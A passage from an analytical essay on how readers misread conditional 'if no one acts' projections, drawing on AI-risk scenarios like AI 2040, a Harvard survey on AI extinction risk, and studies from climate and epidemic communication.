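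But the site had some grounds for its verdict. The scenario does predict how other governments would respond to American policy, and whether they would cooperate matters because the group considers Plan A plausible enough to aim for. The AI Futures Project also used looser wording in the description attached to the *AI 2040* web page, which search engines and social media can display. That description calls *AI 2040* "a detailed forecast and recommendation".

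On the same web page, the group recasts its earlier scenario, saying that AI companies are racing to build AI smarter than humans and that in *AI 2027* it predicted "this" would lead to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. A reader could take that as a forecast of what will happen or as a warning of what the race will cause if nobody ends it. Journalists differed on this question, and the group's summary doesn't settle it.

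Fewer articles reported the baseline than the label. *Axios* reported that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, but not that the group expected it in 2030 without the plan, so its readers couldn't tell how long the delay would be. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both scenarios, did tell *Axios* that the world was "currently on track for this really scary status quo". *F-News* reported both the 2030 and 2040 dates.

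ITmedia described the baseline most fully: if nobody carries out Plan A, companies keep racing, do little or nothing to make AI follow human intentions, and may reach superintelligence as early as 2030. In the same passage, ITmedia reported that the group puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10–30%. ITmedia did not say whether this estimate assumes that nobody carries out Plan A, so it could equally be an overall forecast that allows for some chance of a deal. Readers would naturally take it for the risk without Plan A.

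The slogan is only one possible reason why coverage of *AI 2040* was clearer. The title also contains the word "plan", a proposed treaty is easier to recognise as advice than a story about disaster, and some journalists may have learned from the arguments about *AI 2027*.

### The Harvard survey

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that AI systems trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human goals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed.

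About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They were told to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so this is one of the few survey questions about AI risk that explicitly use something close to a no-action baseline.

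Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% afterwards. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints to describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. With such wide ranges, the median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

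People who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

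The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments. The groups started with similar estimates, so the experts weren't simply more worried to begin with. Kestin and Soares suggest the experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, but only two experts changed their answers, too few to support any explanation.

Respondents also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known only a little. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. In earlier surveys using the same statement, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. These questions measured concern and support without stating any assumption about whether anyone would intervene.

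The audience wasn't typical, since its members chose to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death in its title. Only half of them are in the matched sample. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that people may have felt social pressure to report more worry after the talk. Both also took part in the event they were studying. The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of sitting among worried people or answering the same questions twice.

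### Why the 50% and the 5% can't be compared

Kestin and Soares compare their audience's initial median of 50% with a median of 5% among 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey. They adapted their question from that survey, but the researchers had not been told to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The researchers therefore gave overall forecasts, while the Harvard audience gave conditional ones.

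Suppose someone thinks the risk is 50% if AI companies proceed unimpeded and 5% if governments intervene effectively, and that governments are 90% likely to do so. At Harvard, she should answer 50%. In the researchers' survey, she should answer 9.5%:

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%

Her two answers are more than 40 points apart, yet she holds the same view of AI in both.

Kestin and Soares list the added assumption among the likely reasons for the gap, along with self-selection, differences between the two groups, the use of ranges and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. They accept that the assumption "may have pushed estimates upward", but they treat it mainly as a difference in wording, when in fact it changes which probability respondents were asked to estimate. The two medians would have measured different probabilities even if the same people had answered both surveys on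 the same day.

The assumption probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The woman in the example has to be 90% sure of effective government action, and most of the researchers may not have been that optimistic. People who attend such a talk are also probably more worried than AI researchers. Kestin and Soares could have measured the assumption's effect by leaving it out for a randomly chosen half of the audience.

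Respondents could also interpret the assumption in different ways. "External intervention" clearly covers new laws, but they might wonder whether it covers lawsuits, boycotts or rules already in force. Under the assumption, companies could still slow down or improve safety voluntarily. Some respondents might lower their estimates, reasoning that governments would leave AI companies alone only if the technology looked safe.

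### A randomised test with AI experts

Random assignment deals with some of these problems, because groups that differ only by chance should react alike unless the readings affect them differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used it in a survey of 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Each read one of four short texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on the difficulty of making AI pursue human aims
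- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's older warning, which is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid scenario of the near future
- a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, with no mention of human extinction, as the comparison.

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They also rated how plausible and convincing they found the text. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants rated Russell's excerpt most favourably.

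This result is only weak evidence that scenarios don't change experts' minds. 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. About one in ten of those invited responded, and people already interested in the subject may have been more willing to take part. The result does fit the Harvard survey, where eight of the ten self-described experts didn't change their estimates after an hour of discussion.

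Field's survey questions about technical terms came closer to measuring knowledge. 63% of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People less familiar with the term were somewhat more likely to think that others overstate the risks of AI. Field suggests that scepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation can't establish that, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Participants also rated their own familiarity and weren't tested on whether they understood the idea.

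Field invited participants to say what they found implausible or problematic in the reading. One objected that trends are a poor guide to the future, and another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These comments show whether participants believed the text, but Field does not report asking what they thought it assumed about governments, companies or the public.

### Why changes of opinion can't show comprehension

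Kestin and Soares also did not check whether people had noticed or understood their instruction to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. If the woman with the 50% and 5% estimates had overlooked the instruction before the talk and noticed it afterwards, her answer would have risen from 9.5% to 50%, even if the talk had not made her think AI was more dangerous.

A change of opinion can also result from a misunderstanding. Suppose two people read that the power grid faces a 40% risk of attack if no one acts. One reads 40% as the overall forecast and becomes very worried. The other understands the condition, expects people to act, and worries less. A researcher who measured only concern would find a larger effect on the first reader and might conclude that she had understood the scenario better.

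A reader can understand a scenario without changing her opinion. An engineer could state every assumption in *Situational Awareness* and still reject its conclusions. To find out whether she understood it, researchers would have to ask her to identify its assumptions about what people will do, and to say whether its argument would still be sound if they did something else.

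## Why are conditional projections misread?

To read a no-action baseline correctly, people have to work out what would happen if no one acted, regardless of how likely inaction is, and many find this hard. The evidence comes from psychology, health and climate communication, not from AI, and only some of it concerns comprehension. Other studies measured how high people thought a risk was or which policies they would support.

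### 12% instead of 40%

In the power grid example, there is a 40% chance of an attack if no one acts and a 10% chance if people do, and people are 70% likely to act. In 1,000 such worlds, that works out as follows:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| No one acts | 120 | 180 |
| People act | 70 | 630 |

Suppose no one acts in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds, and an attack follows in 120 of those 300. The probability of an attack if no one acts is therefore 120 out of 300, or 40%. But a reader might instead divide 120 by all 1,000 worlds and get 12%, which is the probability that no one acts and an attack follows.

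A common rule in formal logic gives yet another answer, 82%. Under this rule, an "if" sentence is false only when the condition holds and the outcome doesn't. That happens in 180 worlds, so the sentence would be true in all the others, including the 700 where people act.

Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, tested which of these methods people use. In three experiments, they told participants how often each of the four combinations of p and not-p with q and not-q occurred, then asked how probable "if p then q" was. The results ruled out the method from formal logic. Half the participants correctly considered only the cases where p was true. Most of the others judged how probable it was that p and q were both true.

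Over and Evans (2003), in *The probability of conditionals*, try to explain both answers. They argue that people use a version of the "Ramsey test", in which a person supposes that the condition is true and then judges how likely the outcome is. Someone could stop halfway, picturing the 120 worlds where no one acts and an attack follows but forgetting to compare them with the 180 where no one acts and nothing happens.

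The merged figure can make inaction look less dangerous than it is. At 12%, it is barely above the 10% risk that remains if people act. If action becomes 80% likely, the merged figure falls to 8%, which makes doing nothing seem safer than acting.

Readers of a published baseline usually start from the finished number, not a table of frequencies. Someone may take "a 40% risk if no one acts" to mean that the forecaster sees a 40% chance that no one acts and an attack happens. Inaction alone would then have to be at least 40% likely, but in the example it is only 30% likely. That reader may dismiss the baseline as too gloomy about governments, although it isn't a prediction of what governments will do.

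Campbell and Dowd partly confused a conditional projection with a prediction that both the condition and the outcome would occur when they claimed that Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths was a logical mistake. If total inaction was impossible, the chance of total inaction together with 510,000 deaths was indeed zero. But that doesn't determine how many people would have died if no one had acted.

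The 2003 results may exaggerate how often ordinary readers merge a condition with its outcome. *The probability of causal conditionals*, by Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, reports three experiments with sentences about causes and effects, including sentences about what would have happened in other circumstances. They concluded that people judge such sentences by supposing that the condition holds, rather than by merging it with the outcome. A no-action baseline is a claim about causes, so it resembles these sentences more than "if p then q".

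Even someone who uses the right method in these experiments could misjudge a baseline. If people act more often when a danger is serious, looking only at the worlds where no one acted gives too low a figure, as with the 20% in the second version of the power grid example. Evans, Handley and Over's task did not require participants to allow for this.

### Risk "if you are not vaccinated"

A reader may understand the condition and still replace it with her own expectation of what people will do. Suppose an outcome has a 40% chance of happening if no one acts and a 10% chance if people do. A reader who thinks people are 70% likely to act will turn the 40% baseline into an overall forecast of 19%. One who thinks action is 95% likely will arrive at 11.5%, and one who thinks it is 20% likely will arrive at 34%, though all three accept the same baseline.

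Health researchers have a similar problem when they ask people about their own risk. Suppose Ann thinks she has a 20% chance of catching flu this winter without a vaccine and a 5% chance with one, and she has booked a vaccination. Bob thinks his chance is 10% without a vaccine, and he doesn't plan to get one. If a researcher asks how likely they are to catch flu, Ann will say 5% and Bob 10%, and the researcher might conclude that the people who worry most avoid vaccination. If the researcher instead asks about their risk "if you are not vaccinated", Ann will say 20% and Bob 10%, which shows that the more worried person is the one who booked.

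Ann's plans belong in her answer to the general question, so she didn't misread it. She would be making a mistake only if she included them in her answer to the conditional question.

Waters, Ackermann and Wheeler (2019) observe in *Specifying Future Behavior When Assessing Risk Perceptions* that many theories predict people will change their behaviour when they perceive a high risk, but that studies have had mixed results. Answers like Ann's 5% could be one reason. Many researchers therefore prefer the conditional question, which Strueder, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe as best practice.

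*Eliciting Risk Perceptions* tested whether asking people to estimate their risk if they take no action has a drawback. The study gave 750 Americans information about an unfamiliar fungal disease, and asked them to estimate their risk of catching it and to decide whether they would get vaccinated. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups, two of which estimated what their risk would be if they did not get vaccinated. The third estimated their risk in general, but before learning that a vaccine existed.

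The link between perceived risk and vaccination looked stronger among people who answered the conditional question after making their decision than in the third group. Perhaps people who had just chosen the vaccine justified their choice by rating the disease as more dangerous. Strueder and colleagues considered the effect small and still recommend the conditional question. But a pollster who first asks whether people support an AI law, and then how great the risk would be without it, could exaggerate the link between perceived risk and support in the same way.

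The experiment doesn't show whether people add their own plans to a general question about risk. The third group couldn't have planned to get a vaccine they had never heard of, so in effect they also estimated their risk without one. A test would need a group that knew about the vaccine and answered the general question. The experiment also didn't check whether people who read "if you do not get vaccinated" set their plans aside.

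Ann knows whether she has booked her own vaccination appointment, but someone reading an AI scenario can only guess what governments and companies will do. That uncertainty might make the reader's expectations easier to set aside, because she holds them less firmly, but it might also make them harder to notice.

### "Every colour is a model"

When a chart shows several scenarios, the differences between them come partly from what people do and partly from what scientists don't know. *The unseen uncertainties in climate change* (McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti, 2015) tested whether readers can tell these two causes apart, using a well-known graph of global temperatures up to 2100 from the IPCC's 2007 report.

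Each of the three coloured lines on the graph shows the warming under one scenario of social and economic development, averaged over many climate models. The shading around each line shows how far the models differ. Grey bars at the side give a likely range of warming for each of six scenarios. The gap between the lines therefore depends mostly on how societies develop, while the shading and the length of each bar reflect uncertainty about the climate.

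McMahon and her co-authors interviewed 43 people for about 50 minutes each. Three were climate scientists. The others included members of parliament, officials, journalists, designers and academics, chosen to resemble the people the IPCC writes for. Only the scientists clearly distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty. Most of the others thought each line represented a different climate model, and one government administrator said, "I think every colour is a model".

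On a scale from 0 to 1, the non-specialists scored an average of 0.76 on tasks such as finding the temperature at the end of a line, but only 0.29 on understanding what the graph meant. Before seeing the graph, most could explain roughly how a scenario differs from a model, but they didn't apply this knowledge to the coloured lines.

Participants attributed the whole spread of temperatures to scientific error, including the part caused by society's choices, and so distrusted the forecast. A physicist thought the errors were "huge", and a Swiss member of parliament concluded that nobody could model the climate accurately.

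The same could happen with the power grid. Suppose experts put the risk at 30–50% if no one acts and 5–15% if people do. They agree that action would lower the risk by at least 15 points. A reader who merges the two ranges into "5–50%" will miss this and think the experts know almost nothing.

Many participants also assumed that the lowest line was the best outcome. That line was included for comparison. It showed what would happen if greenhouse gas concentrations stayed at their 2000 levels, which was no longer possible because the world had already passed them by the time the report came out. Readers could make the opposite mistake with a no-action baseline used for measurement, such as the COVID-19 scenario with no vaccination, by taking the highest line on a chart for a future that experts expected.

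These interviews asked a small group of volunteers about one graph, with no second version for comparison. McMahon and colleagues say the results can't be extended to policymakers in general. They also couldn't tell whether people had trouble with such graphs generally or with the difference between scientific uncertainty and society's choices. They suspected the trouble was with graphs generally. If so, the error would be less likely in a written scenario.

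### How much will the sea rise?

People who must turn a range into a single prediction often choose a number from the end of it. In *How much will the sea level rise?*, Juanchich and Sirota showed Americans a bar chart of sea-level projections for 2100, which ran from 10 to 18 inches and were most common near the middle. Participants then completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea will rise ... inches" and estimated the likelihood of the rise they had chosen.

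Three of the experiments used different words, and in each, about 30 people read a sentence without probability figures. "Extreme" means a rise at either end of the chart or beyond it.

| Word in the sentence | Chose an extreme rise |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | 90% |
| Possible | 47% |
| Virtually certain | 20% |

Most people who completed the "unlikely" sentence chose the top of the range or a higher value. How strongly they believed in climate change didn't predict what they chose, so exaggeration by believers doesn't explain the result.

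Participants could sensibly complete a sentence about what is unlikely with an extreme rise, but the estimates they then gave are more worrying. On average, the rises chosen in the "unlikely" group appeared in about 5% of the projections, but participants gave them a 25% chance of happening. Some may have meant "at least 18 inches" when they wrote "18 inches", but across the first experiment, interpreting their answers that way brought the estimates closer to the projections for only 26% of participants.

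The participants wrote predictions rather than read them, so the experiments are better evidence about a journalist summarising a range than about the journalist's readers. Sullum did something similar when he gave Report 9's baseline as 550,000 deaths, the top of its range.

Readers can then add their own error by misinterpreting words such as "possible". Suppose one in twenty attacks on the power grid would cause a month-long blackout. The chance of such a blackout if no one acts is 5% of 40%, or 2%. A journalist correctly writes that a month-long blackout is "possible". According to earlier research that Juanchich and Sirota cite, people take "possible" to mean a probability of about 35–60%. A reader who does so will overestimate the risk about twentyfold.

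### Poorer than today, or poorer than expected?

Readers can misread a baseline even when its condition is clear, because they may compare the result of a policy with the present instead of with the baseline. Suppose the average income in a country is $50,400. In ten years it will reach $60,000 if the government does nothing about emissions, and $58,000 if it cuts them. The policy costs $2,000 compared with doing nothing, but the average income will still be $7,600 higher than it is now.

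The $2,000 is a forgone gain. A reader who mistakes it for a fall from today's level will expect an income of $48,400 instead of $58,000. She will think the policy makes people poorer than they are today, when it delays their reaching $60,000 by less than two and a half years, if incomes keep growing at the same rate.

*Confusing opportunity costs, losses and forgone gains* (Hatfield-Dodds and Morrison, 2010) found that at least one in five Americans and Australians mistakenly saw the costs of cutting emissions as reductions from current income. Support for action was up to 23 percentage points higher when people did not make this mistake. The one-in-five figure is close to a measure of comprehension because it concerns what people believed about the policy, while the 23-point difference measures support.

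The press may encourage the mistake. In *The Effect of Framing and Normative Messages in Building Support*, Hurlstone, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) searched Australian newspapers for statements about the future cost of the country's carbon price. They found ten that presented it as a loss and one that presented it as a smaller gain. *The Age* reported the opposition leader's claim that wages would be almost 1% lower by 2020 "than they would otherwise be". The article then likened this to a salary cut of about $600 a year for someone earning $70,000. The claim compares wages with the baseline, but a salary cut sounds like a drop from current pay.

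The climate minister's reply in the single opposite example wasn't much clearer. The opposition leader had warned that the carbon price would cost the economy a total of $1 trillion by 2050, and the minister answered that the economy would be $41 trillion bigger in 2050 with a carbon price. The opposition leader was comparing the policy with a future without it, while the minister seems to have been comparing 2050 with the present. Both statements could be true, and a voter who heard both would have little idea what the policy cost.

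Hurlstone and colleagues also showed people the same costs in two forms. Participants used a slider to choose how much Australia should cut its emissions, and saw the effect on average income in 2020 as they moved it. In one version, a single downward bar showed the loss compared with what Australians could otherwise expect. In the other, bars showed future income with and without the cuts, and a red line marked the present level of $50,400. People who saw the second version chose larger cuts, in a study of 120 students and another of 1,200 Australians. The effect was small, and in the larger study it disappeared when participants also saw what other people had chosen.

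This doesn't establish that people misread the hanging bar. They may have understood it and disliked it anyway, since people tend to mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain. The researchers measured how large a cut participants would accept, not what participants thought would happen to their incomes. In *How to build support for climate policies?*, an article for the website Shaping Tomorrow's World, they call the misunderstanding the "worse-off" fallacy.

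### Do officials do better?

Officials have more practice with projections than the public, and many can ask the modeller what a line on a graph means. In *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (2026), Christen, Ombajo and colleagues surveyed 143 people about the use of epidemic forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic. 105 of them said they had taken part in policy discussions, in 46 countries altogether. The researchers also interviewed 13 people and used 11 of the interviews.

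Respondents had often seen forecasts that compared one course of action with another. They most often reported receiving projections of how measures against the disease would affect it (65%). Officials and advisers from Sweden, Zimbabwe, Laos and the UK said they had used these comparisons when considering measures such as lockdowns and school closures. One policymaker said it was no longer enough to know what the epidemic would look like without intervention, and that they also needed to know how different policies would change it.

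Thirteen of the 50 respondents from lower-middle-income countries said they had not understood the methods behind the modelling they were using, as did four of the 19 from low-income countries. Only one of the 33 from high-income countries said so, and none of the 14 from upper-middle-income countries.

Respondents in rich countries were more likely to report confusion in their colleagues than in themselves. There, 15% said their colleagues had not understood the methods, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The study's abstract gives a much wider gap, 47% in poorer countries and 3% in rich ones, which doesn't match the detailed results. The higher figures for colleagues may mean that people are reluctant to admit their own confusion, but each respondent also has many colleagues, any of whom could have been confused.

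Christen and colleagues did not give anyone a projection and ask what it assumed. A person can understand a baseline without knowing the model's equations, or follow the equations and still mistake the baseline for a forecast. The respondents were also looking back several years, and the researchers found many of them through professional networks, so people close to modelling were probably over-represented.

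One of the interviews hints at how the condition can get lost in a meeting. A senior public health official in Iceland said that decision-makers wanted to know whether things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". The answer depends on the baseline. An epidemic could be twice as bad as last month and half as bad as it would have been if no one had acted.

Some scientific advisers in Britain had similar worries. For *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface* (2021), McCabe and Donnelly emailed a survey to 174 people, nearly all of whom had belonged to or attended the country's COVID-19 advisory groups. One of the 46 respondents thought that modelling results influenced decision-makers but were often "too focused on a single scenario". McCabe and Donnelly also report a plea by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch for scientists to emphasise the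 "if X" in their results as much as the "then Y". These are the views of people who produce or present models, and nobody tested whether the ministers who received the results understood them.

The most direct evidence about officials comes from the interviews about the IPCC graph. The members of parliament and administrators interviewed knew more about climate change than the academics and communication experts, but they understood the graph no better. None of them could clearly distinguish the effect of society's choices from the uncertainty in the models. The sample was small, but it gives no reason to think that people who work in government are less likely to make this error.

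### Which errors could affect AI scenarios?

People could misread any statement that contains an "if" by merging the condition with the outcome, or by adding their own expectation of action. Neither error requires a graph or a familiar hazard, so both could plausibly occur with AI scenarios. Adding an expectation of action may be especially common, because people disagree so much about whether governments will control AI. Anyone in the Harvard audience who was confident that new laws would pass had to set that confidence aside before answering.

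Whether readers mistake choices for scientific uncertainty seems to depend more on presentation. The IPCC graph had abbreviated labels, overlapping colours and grey bars that many participants couldn't interpret. Most AI scenarios are stories rather than graphs. Readers of *AI 2027* are unlikely to miss that its two endings split at a committee's vote, but they might still think there are two because the forecasters couldn't decide between them.

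Readers of some AI scenarios would be right to treat the differences between outcomes as uncertainty. The endings in the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario differ mostly because of luck with a training run. In the Government Office for Science's scenarios, what the United States and China do is a choice for Washington and Beijing but an uncertainty for a British official. Readers of AI scenarios therefore have to work out which differences are choices, and whose, whereas the IPCC's readers could in principle have learned this from a clearer label.

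The sea-level experiments are harder to apply to AI scenarios, because participants had a chart showing how often each result occurred and few AI scenarios have anything like it. But AI forecasters do publish ranges, such as the AI Futures Project's 10–30% for human extinction, and a headline writer who wants one number may well take the 30%.

These errors can build on each other. Suppose a report puts the risk of an attack on the power grid at 30–50% if no one acts. A journalist picks the top of the range, an editor cuts "if no one acts" to fit the headline, and readers are told there is a 50% chance of an attack. The overall forecast is still 19%. None of the experiments tested what happens when readers drop the condition, although Ferguson's critics made this mistake in public.

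People can confuse a forgone gain with a loss only if they have a present level in mind. Everyone has an income, so the error could easily arise in arguments about what AI regulation would cost. If the economy would otherwise grow by 30% by 2035, a law that left it 3% smaller that year than it would have been would still leave it 26% larger than today. Human extinction has no present level to compare with, because it hasn't happened to anyone.

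When a harm is already growing, the confusion could make a successful policy look like a failure. In the voice fraud example, a licensing law lowers the projected number of frauds in 2030 from 400,000 to 200,000. If there are 100,000 frauds a year when the law passes, the minister can truthfully say that it will halve fraud, and the public will then see fraud double. Voters who expected a fall from today's level will think the law has failed.

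## Which ways of presenting a baseline have been tested, and what did they change?

Researchers have improved people's understanding of projections by asking them about days instead of cases, and by explaining technical terms. Other format changes have made people trust scientists more, accept deeper emissions cuts or feel that a distant danger was relevant to them. None of these results shows whether readers understood what a baseline assumes people will do, and hardly any are about AI.

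### Days instead of cases

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 Swiss university students to imagine a country with 974 cases of a disease. The study took place in March 2020, while Switzerland's schools and most of its shops were closed. With no measures, cases would grow by 26% a day and reach about 1 million in 30 days. Measures such as hand-washing and distancing would slow growth to 9% a day, leaving about 13,000 cases after 30 days. The students were told the two growth rates but not the resulting case numbers, and had to estimate the benefit of the measures without a calculator.

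Students saw that benefit stated either as about 986,000 cases prevented in the first 30 days or as 50 more days before the country reaches 1 million cases. They saw growth stated either as daily rates of 26% and 9% or as the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Each student saw one of the four combinations.

| Growth given as | Benefit asked for in | Correct benefit | Median answer | Underestimated the benefit | Underestimated the spread without measures |
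|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily percentage | Cases | 986,000 | 8,600 | 94% | 90% |
| Doubling time | Cases | 984,000 | 82,000 | 87% | 67% |
| Daily percentage | Days | 50 | 60 | 44% | 42% |
| Doubling time | Days | 50 | 50 | 36% | 21% |

This was a test of comprehension, and the median student in the first row missed more than 99% of the benefit.

The benefit column makes the time format look slightly better than it is. Suppose a student underestimates both growth rates, and so thinks that reaching 1 million cases would take 36 days without measures and 96 with them, instead of 30 and 80. She will say that the measures gain 60 days, when they actually gain 50. But the same beliefs imply that the measures prevent only about 306,000 cases, which is far too few. Her mistake therefore counts as underestimating the benefit only in the case format. The last column avoids this problem because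 it concerns only the baseline, and the time format still does much better there than the case format.

Many students also misjudged the difference between the two futures. Some were asked how many cases would be avoided before they estimated the cases in each future. Of these, 66% of the group given percentages and 76% of the group given doubling times gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two later estimates. Writers who present a baseline and an action scenario should therefore also state the difference between them.

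Warning people that they tend to underestimate may not be enough. Most of the students asked to estimate the number of cases without measures guessed too low. When the researchers later asked them how other people had answered, more than 80% said that most answers were too low. They seem to have known about the tendency but not corrected for it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* already expresses the difference in time, contrasting superintelligence in 2030 with superintelligence in 2040. Readers don't have to calculate either date, so they avoid the task that the students failed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers who can't picture exponential growth find *AI 2027* unrealistic and dismiss it. That is plausible, but the experiments it cites for this, including Schonger and Sele's, are about growth in general, not about readers of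 *AI 2027*.

A pair of dates also suggests that the event will come either way. This suits *AI 2040*, which Axios summarised as the view that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. It doesn't suit the attack on the power grid, which in most cases never happens. A writer could still compare how quickly the risk of an attack builds up. Suppose the risk over ten years is 40% without action and 10% with it. If the risk is the same every year, two years without action would be about as dangerous as ten years with it. Readers may find that easier to picture than 40% against 10%, but the format is untested.

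### "When, not if"

A projection can also sound more certain when it says when a change will happen rather than how large it might be. Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015), in *When, not if*, showed people projections of warming, rising seas, more acidic oceans and shrinking Arctic ice. One group read how large each change might be by a fixed year. The other read the range of years in which a change of a fixed size would occur. The second group considered the threat more serious and was more likely to favour action against it.

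The result didn't hold up in two further experiments, reported in *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?* (Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2019), which both of the original researchers co-authored. In the first, 513 American adults read either that temperatures would rise by 2.9–4.3°F by 2065 or that they would rise by 3.6°F between 2054 and 2083. The two groups were about equally certain that the change would happen and equally concerned about it. Moving the projections closer to the present made no difference either.

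The second experiment used invented diseases, and most of its 214 participants saw both formats. Average concern on a nine-point scale was 5.78 when the date was uncertain and 5.73 when the number of cases was uncertain. The data were about 11 times more probable if the format had no effect than if it had one. Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues recommend treating the two formats as equivalent and add that "when, not if" at least does no harm.

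Both papers measured concern, not comprehension. The first of the later experiments included two questions testing whether people could read a practice graph about emperor penguins, and only 36% answered both correctly. That figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show which format people understood better.

The "if" in the slogan also differs from the "if" in a no-action baseline. In these experiments, it referred to uncertainty about the size of a change, and none of them varied what people did about the danger. A sentence such as "superintelligence is coming, and the only question is when" would remove the "if no one acted" condition from an AI baseline.

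### Showing every estimate

An experiment at the 2015 Paris climate conference came closer to testing how people use a conditional projection. For *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations.

The policymakers first estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C if countries carried out their current pledges. They received no information about emissions after 2030, so they relied on their own expectations. The interviewers then described a path on which emissions stayed roughly constant for the rest of the century, showed them what 30 climate models projected for it, and asked for new probabilities assuming the world followed that path.

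All the charts had a box covering the middle 90% of the models' results, with a line at the average. About a third of the policymakers saw only the box. Others also saw a dot for each model whose result fell outside it, and the rest saw the box with a dot for every model.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' figures almost exactly, and 18% didn't change their answers. Most of the others moved towards the models but stayed closer to their own first estimates. Policymakers who saw a dot for every model were more likely to move towards the models' results, except when judging the chance of more than 4°C.

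Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with business students who had spent months preparing for a mock climate negotiation. (The article gives their number as 140 in one place and 113 in another.) The students started from similar estimates and moved further towards the models, but the type of chart made no significant difference. A format that helps officials may therefore not help other readers, and vice versa.

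It is unclear how much of this is about comprehension. Suppose a negotiator expects countries to cut emissions sharply after 2030, and therefore gives warming below 2°C a 30% chance. If she still says 30% after the interviewer asks her to assume constant emissions, she may have failed to set her own expectation aside, or she may have understood the assumption but think the climate is less sensitive than the models indicate. Bosetti and colleagues accept that well-informed people could reasonably give their own views more weight, and suggest that negotiators may hesitate to depart from their country's position. To tell these explanations apart, they would have had to ask each person what they had assumed about emissions.

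The answers were also less exact than they look, because only 18% of respondents gave four probabilities that added up to 100%. The researchers rescaled the other responses.

An AI forecaster could copy the most successful chart by drawing one dot for each expert's estimate, but the estimates should all rest on the same assumption about what people will do, and the chart should state it. The 30 climate models all estimated the same quantity for the same emissions, whereas AI experts often make different assumptions. If a chart put the Harvard audience's estimates, which assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, beside those of researchers who hadn't assumed this, readers would mistake the difference in assumptions for a disagreement about AI.

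### Best and worst cases

A simpler way to show uncertainty is to give a central figure and both ends of the range. De Witte's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* describes a survey of 1,174 American adults that tested this with a prediction that the sea would rise about 4 feet in the next 100 years. One group read only that prediction, another also read a worst case of 7 feet, and a third read the prediction with both the worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

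Giving both ends of the range, rather than the central figure alone, raised the share of people who reported high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Half of the respondents also read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". With this statement added, the share fell to 4.9 points below that of people who had read only the central figure. The pattern was the same across education levels and political parties.

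The survey measured trust and acceptance, but not whether people understood the range. Earlier COVID-19 experiments by Kreps and Kriner found that emphasising uncertainty could reduce trust, so the benefit may depend on the topic, or on whether the uncertainty has limits.

The sea-level statement also left out any condition. Readers couldn't tell whether a rise of only 1 foot depended on the climate being less sensitive than expected or on countries cutting their emissions. The same format applied to the power grid would produce "the risk is 40%, but it could be as low as 30% or as high as 50%", without "if no one acts". It is safer to give each future its own range: 30–50% if no one acts, and 5–15% if people do. Readers can then see that even the lowest risk without action is twice the highest risk with it.

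The storm-surge result is hard to apply when writing about AI, because much of what writers don't know has no obvious upper or lower limit. The Government Office for Science said it left probabilities out of its scenarios because of this kind of uncertainty. Inventing a range might win a writer trust she hadn't earned.

### Plainer words

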